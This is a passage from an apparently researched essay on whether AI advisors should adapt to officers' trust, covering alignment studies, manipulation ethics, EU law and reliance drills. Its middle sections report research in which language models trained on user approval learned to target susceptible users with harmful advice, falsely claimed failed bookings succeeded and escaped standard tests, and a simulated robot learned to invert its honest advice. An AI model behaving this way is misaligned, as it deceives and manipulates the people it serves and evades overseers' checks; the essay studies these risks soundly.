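To measure an attribute, the researchers present a series of hard choices, such as choosing among five courses of action when there are two casualties. They turn the answers into a probability distribution instead of an average, because a medic who always takes a middle course and one who alternates between extremes could have the same average. They then calculate how closely an AI's distribution matches the medic's. An accurate profile would take an estimated 30 to 50 choices per scenario, but one of their tests used only about 12 per attribute.

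*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a way to align the AI. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the user's own score for that attribute. Say a medic scores 0.8 for volume of life. If the model rates treating three moderately wounded soldiers at 0.9 and treating one critically wounded soldier at 0.2, the AI chooses to treat the three.

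Aligning a model with a particular person can reverse its decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), an unaligned model treats a thief before a bystander because the thief's injuries are more serious. A model aligned with a medic who cares a lot about blame might treat the bystander first.

### What the triage tests found

Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, and found no significant link between alignment and trust. They then revised the scenarios, added a score for the severity of each injury and changed how they estimated people's profiles. In the next test, alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted them for both. The new method may well be better, but adopting it after a disappointing result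 raises the risk of a false positive.

Larger tests also found a link between agreement and trust. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. When an AI made the same choice a participant had made in a similar case, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Explaining the AI's choice made no significant difference.

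In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, the programme's evaluation team (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) tested 64 military medical staff on four other attributes, including how much they favoured their own unit and how much they considered whether patients were to blame for the situation. Alignment correlated with trust at about .22, which accounts for roughly 5 percent of the differences in ratings. Yet when participants had to delegate to either an aligned AI or a baseline AI, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time.

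These results are compatible, because a forced choice can reveal even a slight preference. But the 85 percent figure doesn't show how many would have delegated if they could have refused. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people kept control in 79 percent of the trials where they reported high trust.

According to Kitware, the programme's target for its second phase is 85 percent, up from 60 percent. An AI could meet this target without improving any decisions, and none of these tests measured whether patients would have done better.

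### Resemblance and useful disagreement

An AI can share a medic's priorities and still miss which patient is bleeding internally. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues more generally that delegation should depend on an AI's accuracy and the actions available to it, as well as its values. A well-informed AI with somewhat different values may therefore be a better choice than a poorly informed one with the same values.

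*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) shows how matching can raise trust without clearly improving results. In the experiment, 24 students carried out simulated reconnaissance missions, each with 40 sites to search. At each site, an advisor recommended whether they should use an armoured robot, which protected a soldier from any threat but took about 15 seconds to deploy.

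The right recommendation depends on how much someone values safety compared with time. In the researchers' computer simulation of the task, an injury and a deployment each cost 10 points before weighting. If safety has weight w, time has weight 1 − w and the probability of a threat is p, using the robot at a single site is worthwhile when

wp > 1 − w.

With a threat probability of 50 percent, someone whose w is 0.8 should use the robot, and someone whose w is 0.6 should not.

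One advisor kept fixed weights, while another inferred each student's weights from their choices and adopted them. Students trusted the matched advisor more (0.65 versus 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1) and followed about 36 of its 40 recommendations, compared with 28 for the fixed advisor. They also thought they had performed better, but their performance, scored by their own stated priorities, was not significantly better. Such a small experiment could have missed a moderate gain. The matched advisor had mostly learned to recommend what students would have done anyway, and Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves.

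Matching an officer's priorities could be dangerous in a chain of command. A general who hears that an officer and the AI both recommend a strike may treat this as two independent judgments, when the AI has only copied the officer's priorities. Matching can also reproduce an officer's prejudices. Cohn and colleagues warn that an AI aligned with a medic who cares strongly about quality of life might neglect patients with severe disabilities, and they want medical doctrine to limit personalization.

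Some evidence favours matching. *I Don't Know* (2026) cites experiments which hint that people trust an AI more appropriately when it shares their values. An AI can also share someone's values without agreeing with their decisions.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the decision an advisor recommends from the values it appeals to. They gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work, and used a questionnaire about values to indicate which decision each person would favour. People said which of three AI advisors they would consult. In 40 percent of choices, they picked the advisor that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the advisor that matched both their values and the favoured decision in 31 percent, and the one that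 recommended the favoured decision for other reasons in 29 percent.

People may therefore welcome a challenge based on what they care about. But the questionnaire could have misjudged which decision they favoured, in which case some of them were choosing an advisor they agreed with. The preference also disappeared when people chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the advice first. People rejected all three advisors in 12 percent of choices about which one to consult and 38 percent of choices about which one to let act on their behalf.

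Matching and compensation can call for opposite treatment of the same person. If a cautious commander accepts most advice, a matched advisor would learn to recommend caution, and the commander would readily agree. A compensating advisor would give the commander reasons to doubt its recommendation. Matching uses the commander's priorities as the standard, even if they are bad. Compensation needs another standard for how much agreement is too much, and without known answers, the designer would have to supply it. Uniform advice also involves value judgments, but commanders could at least examine and approve a single set of judgments that applies to everyone.

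A close match would also make over-reliance harder to detect. Guo and colleagues define reliance level using only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first, and a perfectly matched advisor would produce no such cases.

### What an advisor can still adapt

An advisor can adapt to how a commander makes decisions without knowing which decision is right. It can ask for the commander's own view before giving a recommendation, and do so more often with commanders who usually change their minds to agree with the advisor. It can ask for a second option from someone who tends to settle on the first, or point out that a decision can wait until morning. Showing that these kinds of help lead to better decisions would be hard, however, because there is no known correct answer to compare the decisions with, which also makes over-reliance hard to measure.

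Large decisions also contain smaller questions that have correct answers, such as whether the enemy has moved its missiles or how long a convoy will take. An advisor could compensate for an operator's record of trusting it too much or too little on these questions, without making the same adjustment for the final judgment. It shouldn't assume the record applies there, since an officer who defers to AI about travel times may resist its advice about whether to go to war.

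Designers could also use key decision-maker attributes without matching them to anyone. A triage advisor might say that a medic who wants to save the most lives should treat the three moderately wounded soldiers, while one who puts the worst injuries first should treat the critical case. Even a medic inclined to accept whatever the AI recommends would then have to choose between the two. Among topics for future research, McVay and colleagues list the similar question of whether their approach could help people understand the trade-offs between courses of action.

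## When compensation becomes manipulation, and who may control it

A triage advisor that sets out two priorities and lets the medic choose is giving information. A compensating advisor goes further, because its designers built it to use a record of a particular officer's weaknesses to change what that officer does. Good teachers and confidence tricksters both do something similar. Which of them the advisor resembles depends on how it influences the officer and on who decides what the officer should do.

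### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion but disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) groups most definitions under three ideas: manipulation bypasses reason, it tricks people, or it pressures them.

In a well-known version of the first idea, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fuller version, in which the manipulator works "by targeting and exploiting" weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An advisor that secretly estimated an officer's attachment anxiety and chose its words accordingly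 would exert influence that was both hidden and targeted. Its defenders could reply that it offsets the weakness instead of exploiting it, but soothing an anxious officer does both, because it offsets distrust by exploiting a need for reassurance.

Manipulation can be open, though. Many people would call it manipulation when a teenager openly nags a parent for a new phone. The pressure account covers such cases, and would also cover an advisor that repeated its recommendation every ten seconds until the officer gave in. On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a bad reason.

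Good results don't rule out manipulation either. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that people can be manipulated even when they do what they have reason to do, if the manipulator got them to do it for the wrong reason. If an officer accepts a correct classification because the advisor flattered them, this would count as a success in an experiment, but on Renzo's account it could still be manipulation.

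Many philosophers think that manipulation is normally wrong but that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even then, the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work as well. A military that wants to justify manipulative compensation would therefore have to show both that compensation saves lives and that open methods fail.

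Carroll and colleagues adapt these ideas to AI systems, which may manipulate people without any designer intending it. They consider four features:

- incentive: whether influencing people raises the system's score in training
- intent: whether the system behaves as though it is planning how its influence will serve some objective
- covertness: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them
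- harm: whether people end up worse off than they otherwise would have been

All four features are hard to measure. For example, asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes, and measuring harm requires estimating how they would have changed without the influence. Incentive also can't separate good compensation from bad, because both are meant to influence the operator. Intent is little better at separating them. Software that imposes a fixed ten-second pause doesn't plan anything, but its designers meant the pause to have an effect, and Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible in any case.

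### Five tests for an adjustment

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompts the complaint. The accounts above suggest five questions about any adjustment an advisor makes:

- Disclosure: does the operator know that the advisor is adjusting its advice, and how?
- Reasons: does the adjustment work by giving the operator relevant evidence, or time to consider it?
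- Endorsement: would the operator approve of it after learning exactly how it works?
- Purpose: does it help the operator do the task well, or does it serve some other goal, such as a higher acceptance rate?
- Refusal: can the operator get the ordinary advice instead, without being punished for asking?

Here is how six techniques do on these tests:

| Technique | Disclosure | Reasons | Endorsement | Purpose | Refusal |
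|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-explanation | Visible, but its motive may not be | Yes, if the reasons are true | Likely | Good | Easy to ignore |
| Forced pause | Obvious | Gives time to consider them | Likely, except in an emergency | Good if there is time | Only with an override button |
| False "thinking" message | No | No | Unlikely | No benefit shown | No |
| Covert probe | In general terms at most | No, the advice is false | Plausible in training | Indirect, through measurement | Only beforehand |
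| Security cue that raises trust | Rarely | No | Doubtful | Raises trust even in a bad advisor | Not if unnoticed |
| Withheld recommendation | Only if the screen shows it | Removes a possible reason | Depends on the advice | Good if the advice is probably wrong | Only if available on request |

The counter-explanation does best, but it can still mislead. In the earlier example of the unidentified aircraft, the advisor that adapted to momentary trust told the trusting officer about the nearby civilian air route. It told the sceptical officer only about the descent and the radio silence. Both officers saw true statements, but the sceptic could reasonably have assumed that the advisor had listed everything important. The advisor could avoid this by giving both officers the same facts and changing only the order.

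The false "thinking" message that Srinivasan and Thomason tried fails almost every test, and an officer who discovered the trick would have good reason to doubt the advisor's other messages.

A covert probe is also a deception, but people can agree to a deception in advance. Officers could agree to a training course in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong, without being told which ones until afterwards. This is much harder to defend in live operations, where the false advice could do harm.

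Security cues, such as the reminders of loving relationships that Gillath's team used, give no evidence about the advisor. Few officers would want an air defence system to make them think of their families just before it classified an aircraft. A warm voice or a reassuring phrase might have a similar effect and be less noticeable. The test of reasons would rule these out too if they were meant to make a sceptic more trusting.

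Withholding a recommendation, seemingly the mildest intervention, can mislead an officer even though the advisor says nothing false. An officer who sees only a radar track may conclude that the advisor has no opinion. A label such as "assessment withheld because confidence is low", with a button to reveal the assessment, would correct this impression. It would also weaken the intervention, because an officer determined to rely too heavily on the advisor could press the button every time.

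### Does uniform advice manipulate people too?

Supporters of compensation can reply that every display influences people. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the 90 percent survival rate or the 10 percent death rate first, and patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear about survival. An air defence display likewise has to put something at the top of the screen. If influence is unavoidable, the argument goes, designers might as well choose the influence that helps each officer most.

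The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", which are small changes in how people see their options, with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the shove.

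The story is a counterexample to the claim that unavoidable influence justifies any deliberate influence. It doesn't show that compensation is wrong, because Jones wanted to harm his rival, whereas an advisor might be helping the officer achieve the officer's own goal. Uniform advice can also be a deliberate influence. A designer who prints "hostile" in large red letters for everyone has chosen to make people more alarmed.

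Uniform advice has the advantage that everyone can see it. If the red letters are misleading, any officer can complain and colleagues will know what the complaint is about. With adapted advice, each officer sees only one version, with nothing to compare it to, and might never find out that the advisor had been leaving out contrary evidence for months. This is a reason to demand more disclosure from adaptive advisors, and perhaps to let officers see the versions others would have seen.

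### A system that learned whom to mislead

Designers chose all the adjustments discussed so far, but a system that learns from feedback may find others that nobody chose. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training.

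In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. When all the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so. The researchers then had only 2 percent of the users reward encouragement. The text describing these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the text describing the others implied that they were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent and still gave the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

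A profile of how much each officer relies on the advisor could give a model the same kind of clue. Suppose a military retrained its advisor on officers' satisfaction ratings. If trusting officers gave low ratings when the advisor challenged them, the advisor might learn to challenge only officers who enjoy an argument. Officers who rely on it too much would then get the least correction, even though the military collected the profiles to correct their over-reliance.

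Testing could easily miss such behaviour. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible. A trial with real officers might miss it too. If 2 percent of officers are susceptible, a random group of 50 has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of them.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in one where an assistant had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Without the filter, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had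 succeeded. The filter stopped the lying, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A military that banned false statements might similarly end up with an advisor that misled officers through what it emphasized.

Reading the model's reasoning would not necessarily expose the problem. When the researchers let the model write private notes before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Compensation has the same official justification, so an inspector could mistake manipulation for the system working as planned. (The researchers also caution that such notes may not reflect how a model really reaches its answers.)

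These experiments show that training on user approval can produce harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how often it does so in practice, because the users were simulated and the researchers picked situations in which they expected trouble. The effect wasn't limited to one model. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The newer models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested also treated people differently according to their apparent personality, though that study doesn't show that training on user approval was the cause.

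### A robot that gave the opposite advice

An advisor rewarded only for good decisions can become dishonest too. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town. The robot scanned each site for threats and recommended whether the person should put on protective gear, which prevented injury but took time. The robot chose its advice to minimize injuries and delay over the whole mission.

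The researchers compared two assumptions about people who distrust the robot. Under the first, called disuse, a distrustful person ignores the robot and decides alone. Under the second, reverse psychology, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Let t be the person's trust, which in this simulation is also the probability of following the advice. If the robot calculates that the person needs the gear, then under reverse psychology:

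P(person wears gear | robot recommends gear) = t

P(person wears gear | robot recommends no gear) = 1 − t

When trust is t = 0.3, honest advice gets the person to wear the gear 30 percent of the time, and the opposite advice does so 70 percent of the time. The robot's best policy is therefore to give the opposite of its honest advice whenever trust is below about one half.

The robot could also benefit from keeping trust low, because people with very low trust are predictable, which makes them almost as useful to it as people with very high trust. The simulation estimated trust as α/(α + β), where α grew by 10 each time the recommendation matched what was at the site and β grew by 20 each time it didn't. If α is 50 and β is 100, trust is 0.33, and one more apparent failure lowers it to 50/170, or 0.29. In missions that began with trust at 0.33, trust fell to between 0.22 and 0.24 by the end.

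Under the disuse model, in which people ignore advice they distrust, the robot gained nothing by misstating its advice and did not do so. Its honesty therefore depended on the model of human behaviour its designers had given it. When simulated people ignored advice they distrusted but the robot expected them to do the opposite of what it advised, losses from injury and delay were about 14 percent higher than with the correct model (809 points compared with 711, for an accurate robot and low initial trust).

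Guo, Shi and Yang largely corrected the behaviour by adding a reward, largest early in the mission, for recommendations that turned out to be right. But the robot still misstated its advice at the last site, where losing trust could no longer affect later decisions. The correction also raised losses from 768 to 833 points, or about 8 percent, when an accurate robot advised someone who did use reverse psychology.

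No people took part in the study, and trained officers probably don't often do the exact opposite of what a system recommends. It is easier to imagine an officer who habitually takes 20 points off whatever confidence the advisor reports. An advisor rewarded for good decisions might learn to report 85 percent when its real confidence was 65, so that the officer would end up at 65. This would work until the officer noticed the inflated figures and began taking off 40 points. The advisor would be serving the officer's task throughout, so the test of purpose isn't enough by itself. A simple safeguard is to let an advisor change its explanations and timing but never the recommendation or the confidence it reports.

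### Who else could use a reliance profile

A profile that helps an advisor correct an officer could also help an enemy deceive that officer. In the opening example, operator A follows 70 percent of wrong recommendations and operator B follows 10 percent. Suppose they split the shifts equally, and an enemy has found a way to make the advisor mistake a decoy for a missile launcher. An enemy who picks a shift at random will fool the operator 40 percent of the time. One who has seen the profiles will wait for A's shift and succeed 70 percent of the time. For a real attack, the enemy would prefer B's shift, because B rejects 40 percent of correct warnings and A rejects only 5 percent.

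Deleting the profiles wouldn't remove the danger, because anyone who stole the decision log could recalculate them. Officers' writing may also reveal something about them. Wang and colleagues point out that privacy protections for chatbots mostly cover what people explicitly reveal, such as names and locations, although the way people write can also carry psychological information. They suggest that regulators may eventually need to limit psychological profiling by AI companies. For a military, though, the log of accepted and rejected advice is more revealing than officers' writing and probably needs the strongest protection.

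An officer may have more immediate reason to worry about a promotion board. In the earlier example of a staff of 100, one rule for spotting over-reliers from two probes also flagged 17 careful officers. A training system can tolerate such errors because those 17 lose only some time on extra exercises, but a promotion board that treated the flags as proof of over-reliance could damage their careers.

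If superiors could see the profiles, officers would also have a reason to behave in ways that made their profiles look good. They may already have a reason to go along with AI, because someone who accepts a bad recommendation can at least blame the system. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes how someone who overrides a recommendation will take the blame if this goes wrong.

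Still, a commander has a legitimate interest in knowing that an analyst approves most of the bad advice they receive. A workable compromise might be to let training staff see individual profiles and tell the commander only if a proper reliance drill confirms the problem. The analyst could see the same data and challenge it. The military would also have to keep the profiles out of promotion files. A promise to do so wouldn't be enough, because commanders can't easily forget what they know about an analyst when writing an evaluation.

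### Who decides how much reliance is right

Compensation needs a target level of trust, and whoever sets that level controls the officers whose trust is corrected. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call about AI systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to identify bombing targets in Gaza. According to the anonymous sources in these reports, staff who reviewed the recommendations felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, to check only that the person the system had marked was male. According to the same reports, the system erred in about 10 percent of cases.

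These reports don't involve compensation, but they suggest how a superior could misuse it. Suppose an advisor is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a commander who wants speed sets a target of 98 acceptances. Even a staff that accepted all 90 correct recommendations would have to accept 8 of the 10 wrong ones to reach the target. An advisor built to meet this target would treat careful reviewers as under-reliant and try to persuade them.

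A better target would depend on what each error costs. Suppose shooting down an innocent aircraft is k times as bad as failing to shoot down an attacker, and p is the probability that an aircraft is hostile. Firing then has the lower expected cost only if p is greater than k(1 − p), which means

p > k/(1 + k).

If k is 12, p has to be above 12/13, or about 92 percent. At the 65 percent confidence in the earlier example, a sceptic who refused to fire would be right, and an advisor that tried to persuade the sceptic to fire would be making a serious mistake. Choosing k is a moral and legal judgment, not a mathematical one, and the people who answer for the use of force should make it openly rather than leave it to a contractor's default settings or a commander who is behind schedule.

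Amoroso and colleagues want militaries to build AI around human control, assign responsibility clearly along the chain of command and train staff to resist automation bias. They would like a treaty to require this or, failing that, national doctrine and military manuals. An adaptive advisor would also need a rule about who may change the target it adapts toward, and a record of every change.

### What to tell commanders

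Commanders who don't know that the advisor has adjusted its advice to a subordinate may misjudge how independent the subordinate's opinion is. If the advisor gave an analyst three extra reasons to accept its recommendation, the analyst's agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The simplest solution is to send commanders the advisor's original assessment, the analyst's view, and a copy of what the analyst saw.

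This could reveal the profile the military was trying to protect. If only sceptics get supporting explanations, a commander who sees one attached to an analyst's report will know that the advisor has classed that analyst as a sceptic. The advisor could disguise this by occasionally giving each form of help to everyone, as Swaroop and colleagues did in their random mixture. Commanders would then know what influenced a particular report without learning much about the analyst, but some officers would sometimes get help that doesn't suit them.

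### Consent under command

Permission, the usual way to make profiling acceptable, may not mean much in a military. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar case from medicine, in which a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. An officer whose commander asks them to accept a reliance profile has even more reason to agree, since the commander influences their postings and promotion.

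Armed forces already require things that officers can't refuse, such as medical examinations and drills, so the better question may be whether a particular requirement is justified and how far it reaches. A military could make the advisor compulsory but let officers switch off an adjustment in a given case without penalty, and log the choice. It could also have someone outside the officer's chain of command review complaints. An officer in an emergency should always be able to end a forced pause.

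A profile built from an officer's responses to advice concerns how they do their job, which an employer normally has a right to examine. An attachment questionnaire, however, asks how they feel about their romantic partners, and attachment predicts reliance so poorly that making officers answer would be hard to justify.

### What the law and company rules cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It might cover a false "thinking" message that led a doctor to accept a dangerous misdiagnosis, but it almost certainly would not cover an honest counter-explanation.

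The word "purposefully" leaves unclear whose purpose counts. Before the EU finalized the text, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed examining a system's incentives, intent and covertness, much as Carroll and colleagues do. They warned against relying too much on covertness, because guilt trips can be both manipulative and obvious. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer an AI's intention from the intentions of its designers or users, from the product's purpose, or from effects that somebody should have foreseen. The last option matters most for an advisor like the one in the experiments by Williams's team, because its developers might truthfully say they never meant it to single anyone out.

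Article 5 also bans AI systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include attachment anxiety or a habit of over-relying on AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override their output. The article mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. An advisor that pressed sceptical operators hard to agree would be difficult to reconcile with their right to override it.

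The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. The Act does not protect officers using a purely military advisor, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sold its advisor to hospitals or police forces would have to follow the Act for those customers.

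AI companies have published rules for their models, which could apply to a military advisor built on a commercial model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to the test of endorsement above. It also lists flattery and manipulation among the things that people often see as "corrosive". The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from steering users towards the model's own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. This rule might not stop a compensating advisor, because the advisor would be pursuing its employer's agenda rather than its own.

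Under Anthropic's rules, businesses that build products on Claude can give it instructions without explaining them, provided there is plausibly a legitimate reason. Anthropic also tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see these instructions. A military in the same position could order an advisor to treat sceptical officers differently without telling them. The rules give users some protections that a business can't remove. But according to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* webpage, the rules cover the company's general-access models, and some of its specialized models don't fully fit them. A model built for an army might therefore follow different rules.

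## How the proposal could be tested

A test of compensation on serving officers would have to include some deliberately wrong advice, because the advisor's natural mistakes may be too rare to show which officers over-rely on it. Similarly, companies send their staff fake scam emails, and airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

### How a reliance drill works

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose drills in which an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse to see whether staff notice. The aim is to find people who follow the AI on problems they would have solved better alone.

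Investigators first choose a mistake to plant in the AI's advice. It has to be subtle enough to take some care to spot, but bad enough that the operator would have done better without the AI. If the task allows no errors, a small mistake is enough. If speed also matters, a quick, roughly accurate answer may be better than a slow, perfect one, so investigators have to decide how much inaccuracy is too much. If they can't, they can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones operators miss.

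Hunter and colleagues note that an unannounced drill during ordinary work best shows how people behave, but someone may act on the false advice before investigators can step in. They suggest that a hospital could time its drills to avoid emergencies and let some doctors suspend them. For nuclear command and control, and for military operators who watch for hostile activity, they think the danger is always too great, so drills should take place only in a dedicated training environment. A training drill can still last long enough to show whether operators stay alert.

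During the drill, operators should compare the AI's conclusions with other data and report any mistakes. Investigators stop anyone who misses a mistake and flag that person as possibly over-reliant on the AI. Afterwards, they check that the false advice did no damage. They also check whether the drill did less obvious harm by making staff worry constantly about being tricked, reject good advice or switch to an unmonitored chatbot. A debriefing can reduce these problems.

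The first step in correcting an operator is a simple warning. Operators who keep failing might take a course or work from a checklist. If many fail, the organisation may be at fault, and it could add safeguards or, in the extreme case, stop using the AI.

The weak point is the scoring. People pass by reporting every planted mistake, so an officer who objected to everything would always pass.

### Drills and near-drills since 2024

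The closest equivalent so far is a workplace test described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026). Candidates do realistic tasks with a live AI assistant, and some questions ask them to check an AI draft that contains planted errors. Hunter and colleagues got GPT-4o Mini to give a convincing wrong diagnosis just by instructing it to mislead the user. But when Peh and colleagues told a newer model to state a falsehood, it refused all five times, sometimes with an explanation that would have given the test away. They now insert the errors with code after the model has replied, and a military using a commercial model might have to do the same.

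Their scoring also deals with the officer who objects to everything. The draft includes surprising statements that are true, and candidates lose credit for changing them. A standard measure of how well someone tells errors from true statements is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of true statements challenged)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose one officer catches 90 percent of errors but also challenges 80 percent of true statements, which gives a d′ of 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. Another catches only 70 percent but challenges just 10 percent of true statements, for a d′ of 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80. A drill that counted only catches would rank the first officer higher. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product, and their published evidence comes from simulated candidates.

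Two medical experiments were close to drills, and both had worrying results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 percent correctly.

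In the other experiment, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell from 90 percent to zero over four blocks of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 percent, according to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer, a common remedy for over-reliance, did not help, and in the last block physicians who decided first did worse than the others (52 percent against 65). *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports that afterwards only 12.5 percent said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

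Evidence from intelligence work and AI companies is thinner. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten experts accepted fabricated threat reports as often as authentic ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI companies measure how reliably their human reviewers catch problems that automated monitors miss, and says that nobody has run such a test or shared one publicly.

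### What airports learned from planted weapons

Airports have much more experience with planted test images. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing them. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

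In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images, to find how many images it takes to score a screener reliably. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 images per person. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for someone, took 214 on average, and 0.9 took 481.

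These numbers fit a standard formula. If one image has reliability r, then k images have reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A reliability of 0.7 from 100 images implies that r is about 0.023, so two images would have a reliability of only about 0.04. Two probe questions could still be useful for detecting over-reliance, because officers may differ more in how they treat AI advice than screeners did in finding planted items. Most screeners caught nearly nine in ten of these items, which left little difference between them to measure. As their scores rose over the four years, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled, from 93 to 189. A pilot study could measure how much officers differ.

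The scores predicted how well screeners detected real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of detecting the item.

Screeners can sometimes tell that an image is planted, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six. They estimate that removing the misaligned images would raise the share of planted items that screeners miss only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Flaws were rarer in well-filled bags than among loose items in a tray. Similarly, a planted error might be harder to recognise as deliberate in a detailed plan than in a two-line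 message.

The airport's system had two weaknesses that a military should avoid. It did not properly record false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. And screeners who learn that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, an officer who questions a recommendation and hears "this is not a drill" might wrongly assume that the recommendation is sound.

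### A proposed trial

One possible test would place serving officers in a simulated headquarters for six weeks, in teams of five analysts who report to one commander. Online volunteers would be cheaper but might behave differently. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people recruited online erred in 76 percent of the cases that an AI had labelled wrongly, compared with 66 percent for professional tutors.

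The cases would be scripted, with known answers, such as whether an aircraft is hostile or which road is open. In the first week, analysts would work without the AI and fill in questionnaires on attachment and personality. In the second, everyone would get a mixture of forms of assistance while the advisor recorded how they responded. For the last four weeks, each team would be randomly assigned to one of five groups:

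- Uniform advice: every analyst sees the single display that worked best in a pilot study.
- Uniform advice with training: analysts see the same display, practise the task more and see examples of the advisor failing.
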